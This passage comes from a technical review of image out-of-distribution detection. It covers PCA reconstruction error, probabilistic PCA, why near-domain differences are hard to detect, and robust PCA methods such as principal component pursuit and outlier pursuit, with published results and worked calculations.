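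The patches are fairly easy to recognise. Ranking images by edge strength, with the weakest counted as OOD, gave an average precision of about 87.5%. The Gaussian model fails because it assigns higher likelihood to images with less variation, and the patches vary less than CIFAR-10 images. PCA is a different method, but a plain patch also has a small reconstruction error under it. The Gaussian model did no better when the experimenters held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the anomaly, with an average precision of 11.2% compared with about 10% for chance.

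The method used to shrink images can also affect detection. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) shrank photographs of celebrities to the size of CIFAR-10 images and scored them with Glow, a deep generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 53% with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, and 94% with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels and leaves jagged edges. Comparing two detectors is therefore of little use unless both were tested with the same resizing method.

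Swapping the ID and OOD datasets can reverse the result. Suppose two sources have the same mean image, and the second varies less than the first in every direction. A PCA detector fitted to the first then gives the second a lower expected error than its own ID images. A detector fitted to the second gives the first a higher expected error and can work well. The 2022 paper measured such a reversal in a hierarchical variational autoencoder, a deep generative model. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 6.3% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, and 99.4% with the roles swapped. Nobody appears to have published the same pair of tests for PCA reconstruction error on raw pixels.

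One possible fix is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, using Glow on photographs damaged in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Glow's likelihood was very sensitive to noise but was high for blurred and colour-shifted images, and its average AUROC was 36.2%. Their score measures how far the likelihood is from its training average in either direction, then adds the same measure for the likelihood's gradient. It raised the average AUROC to 64.5%, though part of that gain may come from the gradient. For PCA, a lower limit on the error that catches blurred images will also flag some ordinary photographs that happen to be smooth, such as airplanes against a clear sky.

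### Extreme images inside the subspace

PCA also misses images that are extreme in a direction it keeps, such as the uniformly bright 2 × 2 image. The score distance t, whose square is the T² of process control, catches these. To compute t², one divides each squared coordinate by the ID variance in that direction and adds up the results:

t² = z₁²/λ₁ + … + zₖ²/λₖ.

The bright image has t² = 300²/900 = 100, but the checkerboard has t² = 0. A detector therefore also needs the reconstruction error and a way to weigh the two measures against each other.

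Probabilistic PCA, which Tipping and Bishop introduced in 1999, supplies the weights. As *The curse of isotropy* (2023) sets out the model, it treats each image as

x = Wh + μ + ε,

where h consists of k independent standard normal variables, W is a matrix that turns them into an image, and ε is noise with variance σ² in every pixel. The images then follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. At the best fit, this covariance has the same eigenvectors as PCA and the same k leading eigenvalues, but it replaces every discarded eigenvalue with their average, σ². Writing out the normal density p(x) gives

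−2 log p(x) = t² + e(x)²/σ² + constant.

Low likelihood therefore means a large score distance, a large reconstruction error or both. In the four-pixel example, σ² is (13 + 12)/2 = 12.5. Without the constant, ID images score 4 on average, the bright image scores 100 and the checkerboard scores 3,600/12.5 = 288. The ordinary image that is light at the top and dark at the bottom scores 4.4.

The model assumes that the data are normally distributed and have equal variance in all the discarded directions. Photographs violate the second assumption because their variance keeps falling from one component to the next. *Eigengalaxies* (2020), which used the method to assign each galaxy image a likelihood, says that galaxy images are probably not normally distributed, but still describes the likelihood as a useful, consistent measure of how far a galaxy is from the average one.

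Adding the score distance does not help with smooth images. Lowering an image's contrast reduces both t and the reconstruction error, and the most probable image under the model is the mean image, which is a featureless blur for varied photographs.

### Published results on raw pixels

There appears to be no published AUROC for plain PCA reconstruction error on raw pixels with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN, Textures or MNIST as OOD. The closest results cover two pairs of datasets and use the likelihood from probabilistic PCA, which includes the score distance.

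In the first pair, the ID set is Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the OOD set is the handwritten digits of MNIST. Images in both sets are 28 × 28 pixels. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, kept 100 of the 784 components and reached an AUROC of 95.8%. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* reports 95.6% with 100 components and 97.3% with 50. In the second paper, the likelihoods of five deep generative models had AUROCs between 6.5% and 19.7% on the same pair. Digits probably have high reconstruction error because their thin strokes have sharp edges where pictures of shirts and trousers are evenly filled.

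The results conflict for the second pair, CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Just and Ghosal kept 2,500 of the 3,072 components and reported an AUROC of 100%. The average log-likelihood was 5,007 for new CIFAR-10 images and about −227,000 for SVHN's house numbers. The 2022 paper used 50 and 100 components and found a higher likelihood for the house numbers, which it suggests may be because the model describes CIFAR-10 poorly.

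The number of components probably accounts for much of the conflict. With k = 100, a single variance σ² covers 2,972 directions, so the score depends mainly on the total amount of finer detail, and house numbers have less of that than photographs. With k = 2,500, each kept direction has its own variance, and many of these variances are so small that a deviation too faint to see can produce a very large score. Two other results in Just and Ghosal's paper fit this explanation. A normal distribution with no components removed also reached 100%, as did neural networks fitted only to the 2,500 kept coordinates, which contain no information about the reconstruction error. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that reconstruction error separates photographs from house numbers.

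Just and Ghosal also dispute the "sits inside" explanation, because it relies on comparing the datasets one pixel at a time. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance in each dimension, yet the two shapes don't overlap. They found that a flat boundary completely separates Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a tiny neural network using only the first 30 principal components correctly classified 99.1% of the SVHN images and 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

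However, these classifiers learned from examples of both datasets, and an OOD detector usually has only one. PCA would also miss a point in the middle of the ring, because it describes the ring only by its centre and spread, which don't capture the hole. This argument gives reason to expect that a more flexible model could detect the house numbers, but not that PCA could.

The same paper combined PCA with normalising flows, which are flexible neural networks that learn a density by transforming the data step by step into a simple distribution. Just and Ghosal trained three flows on Fashion-MNIST in three forms: the pixels, all 784 PCA coordinates, and only the first 100. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing Fashion-MNIST images from MNIST digits.

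| Model | Pixels | All PCA coordinates | First 100 coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAF, 5 steps | 91.8% | 84.3% | 97.8% |
| MAF, 10 steps | 73.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% |
| BNAF | 50% | 83% | 99.1% |

All three flows did best on the first 100 coordinates, which exclude the reconstruction error. The digits are therefore unusual within the principal subspace as well as outside it. Probabilistic PCA, at 95.8%, came close to the flows with far less computation. The best flow's remaining errors involved the digit 1, which it gave a much higher likelihood than the other digits, apparently because a 1 looks like a pair of trousers.

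### Tests with autoencoders

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that an autoencoder without nonlinear steps finds the same subspace as PCA. Nonlinear autoencoders can therefore be expected to miss some of the same images as PCA. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) looked for images that are extreme but easy to reconstruct. They trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit and treated the other nine as OOD. One autoencoder trained only on zeros reconstructed some other digits with less error than about half of the new zeros.

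Their explanation is the same as the one above for PCA, that the network can reconstruct anything close to a certain curved surface, including points far from all the training images. As a remedy, they added a second measure to the reconstruction error, the Mahalanobis distance between an image's compressed code and the average training code. This distance generalises the score distance to coordinates that may be correlated. They divided each measure by its standard deviation on held-out images of the training digit, so that neither dominated the sum.

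For each digit, Denouden and colleagues compared reconstruction error with the combined score, using the network size that suited reconstruction error best. The combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It raised the AUROC from 77.8% to 83.6% for networks trained on the digit 8, but lowered it from 92.0% to 80.2% for the digit 5. The size of the code also mattered a great deal. The combined score raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 93.7% for the digit 2 with a code of 64 numbers, but lowered it from 84.8% to 77.3% for the digit 0 with a code of 512 numbers. They ran all of these tests on MNIST and left more complex photographs to future work.

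Later papers found that the problem was wider. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) trained autoencoders on nine digits and tested them on the tenth. With reconstruction error as the score, the average AUROC was 67.7%, but it was only 13.1% when the missing digit was 1. The paper attributes this to the network's ability to assemble a 1 from parts of the other digits. Its method searches during training for images that the network reconstructs too easily and raises their error. This increased the average AUROC to 95.5% and the score for 1 to 91.9%.

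Autoencoders also struggled to distinguish SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports no good result on this task, because the networks reproduced the house numbers almost unchanged. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) reports an AUROC of at most 69.6% for networks that compress the image. Networks without a compressing layer reached 85.7%, although in principle they could learn to copy any input perfectly.

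*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) also combines two scores, adding a penalty for atypical inputs to a normalising flow's reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, the combination ranked first among the methods compared and reconstruction error alone ranked second. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, reconstruction error alone did well and the penalty made little difference.

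## Why are near-domain differences hard to see?

A photograph of a deer in a field and one of a horse in a field have similar values at most pixels. Both have sky above, grass below and a brown animal in the middle, so a PCA detector fitted to horse photographs will probably reconstruct the deer about as well as it would a new horse. Near-OOD images are hard to detect because they vary along the same main directions as ID images, the features that distinguish them often change the pixel values only a little, and PCA ranks directions by variance rather than meaning.

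### Shared directions of variation

Neighbouring pixels are correlated in nearly all photographs, so varied image collections tend to have similar leading components. A near-OOD source also has about the same mean image and amount of fine detail as the ID source. The expected-error formula therefore gives nearly the same average error for both sources.

The ID classes also share directions with one another, and PCA tends to keep the shared ones first. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which an ID set contains equal numbers of images from M classes. Every class varies along the shared directions with variance s². Each class also has its own directions, along which it varies with variance c² and the other classes do not vary. Over the whole set, the variance is still s² along a shared direction but only c²/M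 along one class's own direction, because only 1/M of the images vary along it.

PCA therefore keeps shared directions before class-specific ones whenever s² is larger than c²/M. With ten classes, a direction specific to horses ranks above a shared one only if the variance of horse images along it is more than ten times the variance along the shared direction. The model assumes that all classes have the same mean image and that their class-specific directions are perpendicular, which is only roughly true of photographs. The shared directions are also the ones along which a new class of photograph is most likely to vary.

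### Differences that change few pixels

Suppose a brain scan of 256 × 256 pixels contains a round lesion with a radius of 20 pixels. The lesion covers 1,257 of the 65,536 pixels, or 1.9%. If the reconstruction error at each lesion pixel is twice the usual amount, the squared error there is four times as large, but the squared error of the whole scan rises by only about 6%. The squared errors of two healthy people's scans may well differ by more than that.

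*Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses this dilution in cross-sectional scans of the retina, where many lesions are small. Its score is the average of the largest 5% of pixel errors. In the example, that would be 3,277 pixels, and the lesion could make up more than a third of them.

Reconstruction error reveals a lesion only if the lesion's errors are among the largest in the scan. In *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) point out that models reconstruct healthy tissue imperfectly, especially at edges, and that these errors can exceed those of a lesion. They tested this by placing artificial lesions with a 20-pixel radius in healthy brain scans, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.446 inside the head. In place of a trained model's reconstruction,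 they used a blurred copy of the healthy scan, which imitates the output of a model that removes the lesion perfectly and makes mistakes only in fine detail.

Even slight blurring made lesions with pixel values between 0.2 and 0.6 much harder to locate, because much of the healthy tissue has similar values. Texture made almost no difference. Shuffling the pixels inside the lesion, which destroys all structure but keeps the average brightness, gave about the same result as a plain grey disc.

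When Meissen and colleagues tested trained autoencoders on scans with lesions, the models with the lowest reconstruction error tended to locate lesions worst, because they reproduced the lesions too. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) reports that reconstruction quality is only weakly related to detection in chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. Tumour cells in tissue samples were an exception, and accurate reconstruction helped there because recognising the cells depends on their shape.

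*Compression-Driven Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI Using an Interpretable Quantum Autoencoder* (2026) reports that the scores of normal scans and scans with tumours overlap heavily, and attributes this partly to the tumours' small size. The two groups came from different patients and scanners, which could have made them easier to separate.

### Variance and meaning

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how much different principal components reveal about an image's class. They projected images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, onto some of the components, then trained and tested a small neural network on the result. The network classified 45% of test images correctly using the leading components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using the trailing components, which hold 20% (the two sets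 overlap slightly). The trailing components had no such advantage for images without backgrounds, where the object accounts for most of the variance.

Reconstruction error comes from the trailing components, but the PCA detector uses only their total length, while the network could also use the pattern in them. A deer's antlers and a horse's mane might leave residuals of the same length. The 45% accuracy is also far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so the principal subspace contains a good deal of information about an image's class, and reconstruction error ignores all of it.

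### How large must the difference be?

The slightly altered 2 × 2 image escaped detection because its error was within the ordinary noise. In a larger image, noise from thousands of directions adds up. For 32 × 32 colour images, a detector with k = 72 discards 3,000 of the 3,072 directions. If ID images deviate along each discarded direction independently, with a standard normal distribution, the squared error is the sum of 3,000 squared normal variables. It has a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,000), or about 77.

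Assume also that OOD images have the same noise plus a fixed shift, and let D be the squared length of the shift in the discarded directions. Their squared error has a mean of 3,000 + D and a variance of 6,000 + 4D. With so many terms, both distributions are close to normal, which gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(D / (2√(3,000 + D))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Added squared error, D | AUROC | FPR95 |
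| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 67% | 84% |
| 100 | 82% | 64% |
| 200 | 96% | 19% |
| 500 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

A tenfold increase in D improves the detector from poor to almost perfect. This is one reason the same method can do well on a distant domain and badly on a near one.

The shift in the first row has length √50, about seven times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. A detector that measured only the deviation along the direction of the shift would have an AUROC above 99.999%. But reconstruction error also includes the noise from 2,999 other directions in which nothing has changed. Fitting PCA to ID images alone cannot reveal the direction of the shift.

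Shifts are harder to detect in real images than these figures suggest, because some photographs contain much more fine detail than others. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, criticise the usual reconstruction score for not adapting to this natural variation in error among normal samples. Suppose the noise variance differs from image to image, with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. The standard deviation of the ID images' squared error then rises from 77 to about 605. A shift that adds 500 to the squared error now gives an AUROC of only 72%, and one that adds 50 gives 52%.

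### Why a different k does not solve the problem

As with the 2 × 2 images, a larger k may keep the difference out of the error, while a smaller k adds ordinary variation to the error. The table shows the size of both effects for the shift that adds 50. For the last row, where PCA keeps no components, the calculation assumes that each of the 72 leading directions has a variance of 100 and that the shift adds another 50 along them.

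| Components kept | Location of the shift | Added squared error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | Discarded directions | 50 | 67% |
| 1,572 | Spread evenly over the 3,000 directions | 25 | 63% |
| 1,572 | Only in the 1,500 directions still discarded | 50 | 74% |
| 1,572 | Only in the 1,500 directions newly kept | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | Leading and trailing directions | 100 | 52% |

Even in the best case, when half the noise disappears and the whole shift remains, the AUROC rises by only seven points. The opposite change doubles the added error but also raises the standard deviation of the ID images' squared error from 77 to about 1,200.

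PCA can also miss OOD images that combine features of different ID classes. Suppose some ID images have a stripe of varying brightness along the top and others have one down the left side, but none has both. PCA needs a component for each stripe to reconstruct all the ID images, and with both components it also perfectly reconstructs an image with both stripes. Yamaç and colleagues prove that any linear method that reconstructs every ID class perfectly must also reconstruct every mixture of them. They call this "join blindness". If the ID classes lie exactly in their own subspaces and the OOD images are all mixtures of them, every image has an error of zero and the AUROC is 50%. With fewer components, PCA loses part of the ID classes, so ID images have large errors too.

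Bouman and Heskes (2025) found in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that nonlinear autoencoders can also reconstruct points between groups of training points. This matters for near-OOD images because they often combine familiar parts in a new way.

Yamaç and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, in which an autoencoder learns the digits 4, 5 and 7 and the other seven digits are OOD. The AUROC was 86.6% with a code of two numbers and 89.3% with nine, but the larger network still reconstructed the digit 1 with little error. They then trained the network to keep its reconstructions close to the clean digits and away from deliberately damaged copies, and added a second network that did the same for the codes. With two more training changes, the AUROC reached 92.9%. A nonlinear network can therefore miss fewer near-domain differences, but this one needed an extra training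 signal to do so.

### Too few images to estimate the ID distribution

The calculations so far assume that the detector knows the ID distribution exactly. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) studied what happens when the detector has to estimate that distribution from a limited sample. They analyzed Mahalanobis distance, which, unlike PCA reconstruction error, scales the deviation in each direction by the estimated standard deviation in that direction.

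They drew training and test points from the same normal distribution, with variance one in each of 2,000 dimensions, and estimated the mean and covariance from the training points. A typical point lies √2,000, or about 45, from the true mean. With 5,000 training points, standard theory gives a distance of about 58 between a typical new ID point and the estimated mean. This distance is larger because the estimated covariance is too small in some directions by chance, and dividing by it exaggerates the deviations of new points there. With 5,000 points, the detector could recognise outliers only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000, the limit fell to about 50.

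Maciejewski and colleagues then shifted the test points to imitate OOD data. With 5,000 training points, the distances of ID points were practically indistinguishable from those of points shifted by 8. Increasing the sample to 50,000 improved the separation. A shift of 32 was so large that the estimation error no longer mattered.

More data would not have made the smaller shift easy to detect. Even if the covariance were known exactly, the formula above would give an AUROC of only 76% for 2,000 directions and D = 8² = 64. A robust covariance estimator, designed to resist outliers, did worse in high dimensions because it placed new ID points even farther from the model.

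PCA reconstruction error avoids the most damaging step, division by very small estimated variances. But errors in the estimated subspace still add noise to the score by letting in some of the ID images' ordinary variation. The leading components estimated from 50,000 photographs should be fairly accurate, but later ones have similar eigenvalues and are harder to tell apart.

### Tests on pixels

Wang, Dai and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020). They suspected that detectors did well on standard benchmarks because of low-level differences between the datasets. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, after removing from CIFAR-100 all vehicles and all animals except insects. The remaining classes have little in common with those of CIFAR-10, but the images share its style.

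The simplest model tested was a single normal distribution fitted to the pixels, which uses the same mean and covariance matrix as PCA. The tests also included PixelCNN++, a deep network that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and variational autoencoders (VAEs).

One score, a white-noise test, predicts each pixel value from earlier ones and measures how strongly the prediction errors are correlated from row to row. For in-distribution images, these correlations should be close to zero. The VAE version applies the test to what remains after subtracting the VAE's reconstruction from the image. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

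| Model | Score | CIFAR-100 subset | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal distribution | Low likelihood | 56% | 2% |
| Normal distribution | Unusually low or high likelihood | 59% | 76% |
| Normal distribution | White-noise test | 60% | 95% |
| PixelCNN++ | Low likelihood | 49% | 16% |
| PixelCNN++ | White-noise test | 58% | 83% |
| VAE, 64-number code | White-noise test | 84% | 67% |
| VAE, 512-number code | White-noise test | 80% | 88% |

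With the normal distribution, the white-noise test almost solved the house-number task but was only slightly better than chance on the CIFAR-100 subset. PixelCNN++ did no better on the subset, so the simplicity of the linear model is not the whole explanation. None of these scores is PCA reconstruction error, but the likelihood of the normal distribution covers every direction, including the discarded ones. Reconstruction error would probably not do much better. (The 2% on SVHN contradicts the 100% that Just and Ghosal reported for a normal distribution on the same pair, so such results evidently depend on details of the fitting.)

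The VAE results suggest that a residual can contain evidence of a new class even when its length gives no sign of one. The white-noise test checks the residual for leftover structure, such as the outline of an object, instead of measuring its length. The test no longer consistently beat plain likelihood on artificial images that Wang and colleagues generated to differ more subtly in content.

More recent results on a related task are not much higher. Yamaç and colleagues compared 13 detectors, none of them PCA, that were trained on the pixels of one CIFAR-10 class and tested on all ten. The average AUROC ranged from 54.4% to 71.7%, and the two best detectors were their own. They chose when to stop training using a validation set that included anomalies, which a detector fitted only to ID images would not have.

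*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* reports results for PCA on altered images instead of new classes. PCA fitted to the pixels of ordinary MNIST digits had an AUROC of 100% for digits with added stripes or isolated noisy pixels, and 96.3% for digits in a different position. The AUROC was only 55.5% for slanted digits, 24.9% for rotated ones, 24.3% for motion-blurred ones and 14.5% for rescaled ones. Blurring removes fine detail, and the resampling used to rotate or rescale a digit may do the same. In 2026, Yamaç and colleagues found a similar reversal with a VAE trained on sharp photographs, which had an average AUROC of 13.3% for blurred ones.

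The review also tested PCA on photographs of 15 kinds of manufactured object and material, some of which showed defects. PCA's AUROC averaged 76%, compared with 63% for an autoencoder and 88% for a deep network trained to recognise normal examples. PCA's results ranged from 45.6% for carpet to 98.3% for toothbrushes.

A detector can score well without finding the defect. On wood, a method that measures how close an image is to the training images achieved an AUROC of 94.7%, but an analysis of its decisions showed that it was responding to the vertical grain rather than a liquid stain. When the experimenters blurred the images horizontally to suppress the grain, the AUROC fell to 87%, which they considered more realistic. PCA scored 90.4% on the same wood images, and the review includes no analysis of which pixels were responsible.

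## How does robust PCA fit a subspace to contaminated images?

A larger fitting set only partly protects ordinary PCA from a stray image. For example, 50 points at (1, 0), 50 at (−1, 0) and one outlier at (0, 20) have a mean of about (0, 0.2). The squared deviations from this mean add up to 100 horizontally and 396 vertically, and nearly all of the 396 comes from the outlier, so the first component is vertical. With k = 1, the outlier has a reconstruction error of 0 and every normal point has an error of 1, the same reversal as in the two-pixel example.

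The component turns once the outlier is more than √101 (about 10) units above the normal points. With 10,000 normal points at the same two positions, the outlier would have to be about 100 units away. The distance needed to turn the component therefore grows only with the square root of the number of normal points.

Outliers can determine later components more easily than early ones, because ID images vary less along the later ones. Suppose PCA again keeps 217 components of CIFAR-10, and v is the average variance of a pixel value. The squared deviations of all 50,000 images along an average discarded direction add up to about 2,700v. One image of pure noise with variance v in every value has a squared length of about 2,855v outside the principal subspace. Adding that image to the 50,000 would create a component for the noise that ranks above many of the components from real images, and enough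 near-copies of it could bring that component into the principal subspace.

A simple repair for the 101-point example is to centre the points on the median of each coordinate, (0, 0), instead of the mean, and then divide each point by its distance from this centre. This moves the outlier to (0, 1) and leaves the normal points where they are. The squared deviations now total 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the first component is horizontal. The scaled points are used only to find this component. On the original points, the error is 20 for the outlier and 0 for the normal points.

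### Corrupted pixels and foreign images

A collection of face photographs can contain two kinds of outlier. Sunglasses corrupt only the pixels around the eyes, whereas a photograph of a car included by mistake is an outlier as a whole. Lerman and Maunu (2018), in *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery*, warn that the literature uses the name "robust PCA" for methods aimed at either problem, although the methods differ. They prefer to reserve the name for the problem of corrupted entries, such as pixels, and to call the problem of wholly outlying data points "robust subspace recovery".

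A method designed to handle foreign images looks for the clean images and gives the others little or no weight. This fails when errors are scattered over all the images. If one pixel value in a thousand is wrong at random, only 4.6% of CIFAR-10 images have all 3,072 values right. Discarding the rest would waste almost all the data, and the method would lack the clean majority it relies on.

Robust PCA methods for corrupted pixels suit images with sunglasses, dust on the lens or burnt-in text. They keep every image and look for the values that don't fit. They need most of each image to be sound, so they don't work when the whole image is foreign. Foreign images are the more natural concern for OOD detection, because an OOD image that leaks into the training data is foreign throughout.

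### Principal component pursuit

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, developed the best-known method for corrupted pixels, principal component pursuit. It places n images of d pixel values side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and splits X into two matrices, L and S. L should have low rank, which means that a few components reproduce all its columns. S should be sparse, with most entries equal to zero. Searching directly for the lowest rank and the fewest nonzero entries is computationally hopeless, so the method solves a convex problem instead, one without false minima:

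minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = X.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values. For a centred matrix, the square of each singular value is n times the variance along one component. The ℓ₁ norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. The weight λ is 1/√max(n, d), and the theory behind the method doesn't require tuning it.

The penalty for a corruption depends on whether it goes into S or L, and comparing the two penalties shows which corruptions the method can remove. Suppose there are at most 10,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels, so that λ = 0.01, and each affected pixel is off by 100 grey levels. The figures for L are approximate and assume the corruption is perpendicular to the ID components.

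| Corruption | Cost in S | Cost in L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel of one image | 1 | 100 |
| A 20 × 20 patch in one image | 400 | 2,000 |
| The same patch in 100 images | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Every pixel of one image | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Every pixel of five identical images | 50,000 | 22,400 |

A stray pixel or a small patch is much cheaper in S, so it stays out of the components. But the cost in S grows in proportion to the number of affected images, while the cost in L grows only with its square root. Once the same patch appears in more than 25 images, L becomes the cheaper place, and a watermark in a fixed corner turns into a component. For a single foreign image the costs are equal, and a group of similar ones is cheaper in L. The method would then build a component for the very images it should exclude. (The comparison covers only the two extremes, and the best solution may divide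 a corruption between L and S.)

The algorithm alternates between updating L and S. It also uses a fixed positive number β and a third matrix, Y, which accumulates the mismatch between X and L + S. S and Y start at zero, and each round has three steps.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of X − S + Y/β, subtract 1/β from every singular value, and set any that become negative to zero. The result is the new L.
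2. Move every entry of X − L + Y/β towards zero by λ/β, and set those that would cross zero to zero. The result is the new S.
3. Add β(X − L − S) to Y.

The first step is singular-value thresholding. With 1/β = 3, singular values of 50, 12 and 2 become 47, 9 and 0, so the rank falls from three to two. The second step is soft thresholding. With λ/β = 3, entries of 10, −5 and 2 become 7, −2 and 0. Candès and colleagues stop when the length of X − L − S, as one long vector, is at most a ten-millionth of the length of X. (The 2009 version of their paper prints the first two steps with different thresholds and one reversed sign, which do not follow from its own formula.)

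Their main theorem says when the split is exactly right. For an n × n matrix, the method recovers the true L and S with high probability if

rank(L) ≤ a·n/(ν(log n)²) and the number of corrupted entries is at most b·n².

Here a and b are constants that the theorem does not specify, and ν measures how concentrated the components are on a few pixels or a few images. It equals 1 when they are perfectly spread out. The errors can be any size, but their locations must be random. Spread-out components and random error locations keep the problem solvable. A matrix with a single bright entry is both sparse and rank one, so no method could determine whether it belongs to the sparse part or the low-rank part. If the errors fill an entire column, they can erase the original image and leave nothing to recover it from.

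Candès and colleagues tested the method on random matrices with 500 to 3,000 rows and a rank of about 5% of the number of rows. With 5% or 10% of the entries corrupted, it recovered L with a relative error below 0.001% in at most 17 decompositions. Real images took far longer. A 200-frame video of an airport hall took 806 rounds and about 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time, and 58 photographs of one face under different lighting took 642 rounds and about 11 minutes.

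In the video, L contained the hall and S contained the people walking through it. One person who never moved ended up in L, as the comparison of objective values predicts. For the face, S contained shadows and highlights. Pedestrians and shadows cover connected regions, so the theorem does not guarantee these results, which were judged by eye. *Innovative Hybrid Approach for Masked Face Recognition Using Pretrained Mask Detection* (Eman, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of split to separate the masked and visible parts of a face.

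Photographs also break the assumption that L has exactly low rank, because the fine detail that the leading components miss is spread over all the images. The constraint L + S = X forces this detail into either L or S. In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) relax the constraint to allow small noise in every entry. They prove that the error in L is then at most proportional to the noise level, even when a fixed share of the entries is grossly wrong.

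Principal component pursuit splits only the images in X. To score a new image, one can take the leading left singular vectors of L as the columns of U and compute the usual reconstruction error. If the new image is partly occluded, the occluded pixels distort all the coordinates in the ordinary projection. Choosing the coordinates z that minimise the sum of absolute differences between the image and Uz keeps most of the error in the occluded region, but requires solving a small optimisation problem for every image.

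### Outlier pursuit

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, changed one term of the objective to handle foreign images. They split X into L and a matrix C that should have few nonzero columns, and

minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖C‖₁,₂ subject to L + C = X,

where ‖C‖₁,₂ is the sum of the lengths of C's columns. A column now counts as a unit however many of its pixels are wrong. The algorithm again shrinks singular values to update L, but to update C it shrinks whole columns. With a threshold of 3, a column of length 10 keeps its direction and gets length 7, while a column of length 2 becomes zero.

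The recommended weight is λ = 3/(7√m), where m is an upper limit on the number of outliers. This weight solves the problem with groups of outliers. If m identical foreign images have length ℓ and are perpendicular to the ID components, putting them in L adds √m·ℓ to the objective, while putting them in C adds λmℓ, which is only three sevenths as much. A smaller λ would separate them even more clearly, but if λ were too small, moving ordinary images into C would also lower the objective.

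Both demands on λ can be met only if outliers are rare. Let γ be the share of outliers and k the dimension of the true subspace. Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds the subspace exactly, along with every outlier outside it, if

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121νk).

In this formula, ν measures only how evenly the clean images cover the directions of the subspace. At its best value of 1, the guarantee holds for up to 0.74% outliers in the dataset when k = 10, and up to 0.07% when k = 100, or 37 images among 50,000. If the clean images also contain noise, the constant 121 rises to 1,024, which lowers these limits further.

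No method can do much better without knowing more about the outliers. If k is 10 and the images form eleven equal groups, each lying along its own direction, then any ten groups span a ten-dimensional subspace that leaves out the eleventh, and nothing in the data indicates which group is foreign. Outliers making up 1/(k + 1) of the images, here 9.1%, are therefore enough to make the problem unsolvable in the worst case.

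Outliers that don't resemble one another are much easier to handle. In simulations with 400 points in 400 dimensions, outlier pursuit succeeded with 100 random outliers and a subspace of dimension 20. When all the outliers were copies of one point, it succeeded only while the fraction of outliers multiplied by the subspace's dimension stayed below a limit, consistent with the theory.

The method returns a basis for the subspace, which makes new images easy to score, and identifies the outliers among the fitting images. It doesn't restore them, since a wholly foreign image has no clean version. In a test on handwritten digits, it flagged all 11 sevens mixed in with 220 ones, but it also flagged two of the ones, which were written unusually. A robust method can't distinguish a foreign image from a rare but legitimate one by its position alone. If 1% of the ID images belong to an unusual subgroup,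 the fitted subspace may not capture that subgroup, in which case the detector will flag its members.

### Spherical PCA, L1 variants and ROBPCA

Statisticians have worked on foreign points for much longer. Their simplest method, spherical PCA, corrected the fit in the 101-point example. It centres the data robustly, scales every point to unit length and applies ordinary PCA. It takes one pass, and no image can have more influence than another, however extreme it is.

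Because spherical PCA gives every image equal influence, many images very close to the centre can distort its result, as Lerman and Maunu point out. If 60 points at (0, 0.01) and 60 at (0, −0.01) are added to the 100 normal ones, ordinary PCA would hardly change, because their squared deviations add up to only 0.012. After scaling, however, they contribute 120 to the vertical direction against 100 for the horizontal, so the component turns to the vertical.

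L1 variants replace squares with absolute values, so that large deviations count for less. One variant minimises the sum of absolute pixel differences between the images and their reconstructions:

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Uzᵢ‖₁.

It amounts to assuming that pixel errors follow a Laplace distribution, which allows large errors more often than a normal distribution does. It therefore suits corrupted pixels. The other variant maximises the sum of the absolute coordinates along the components:

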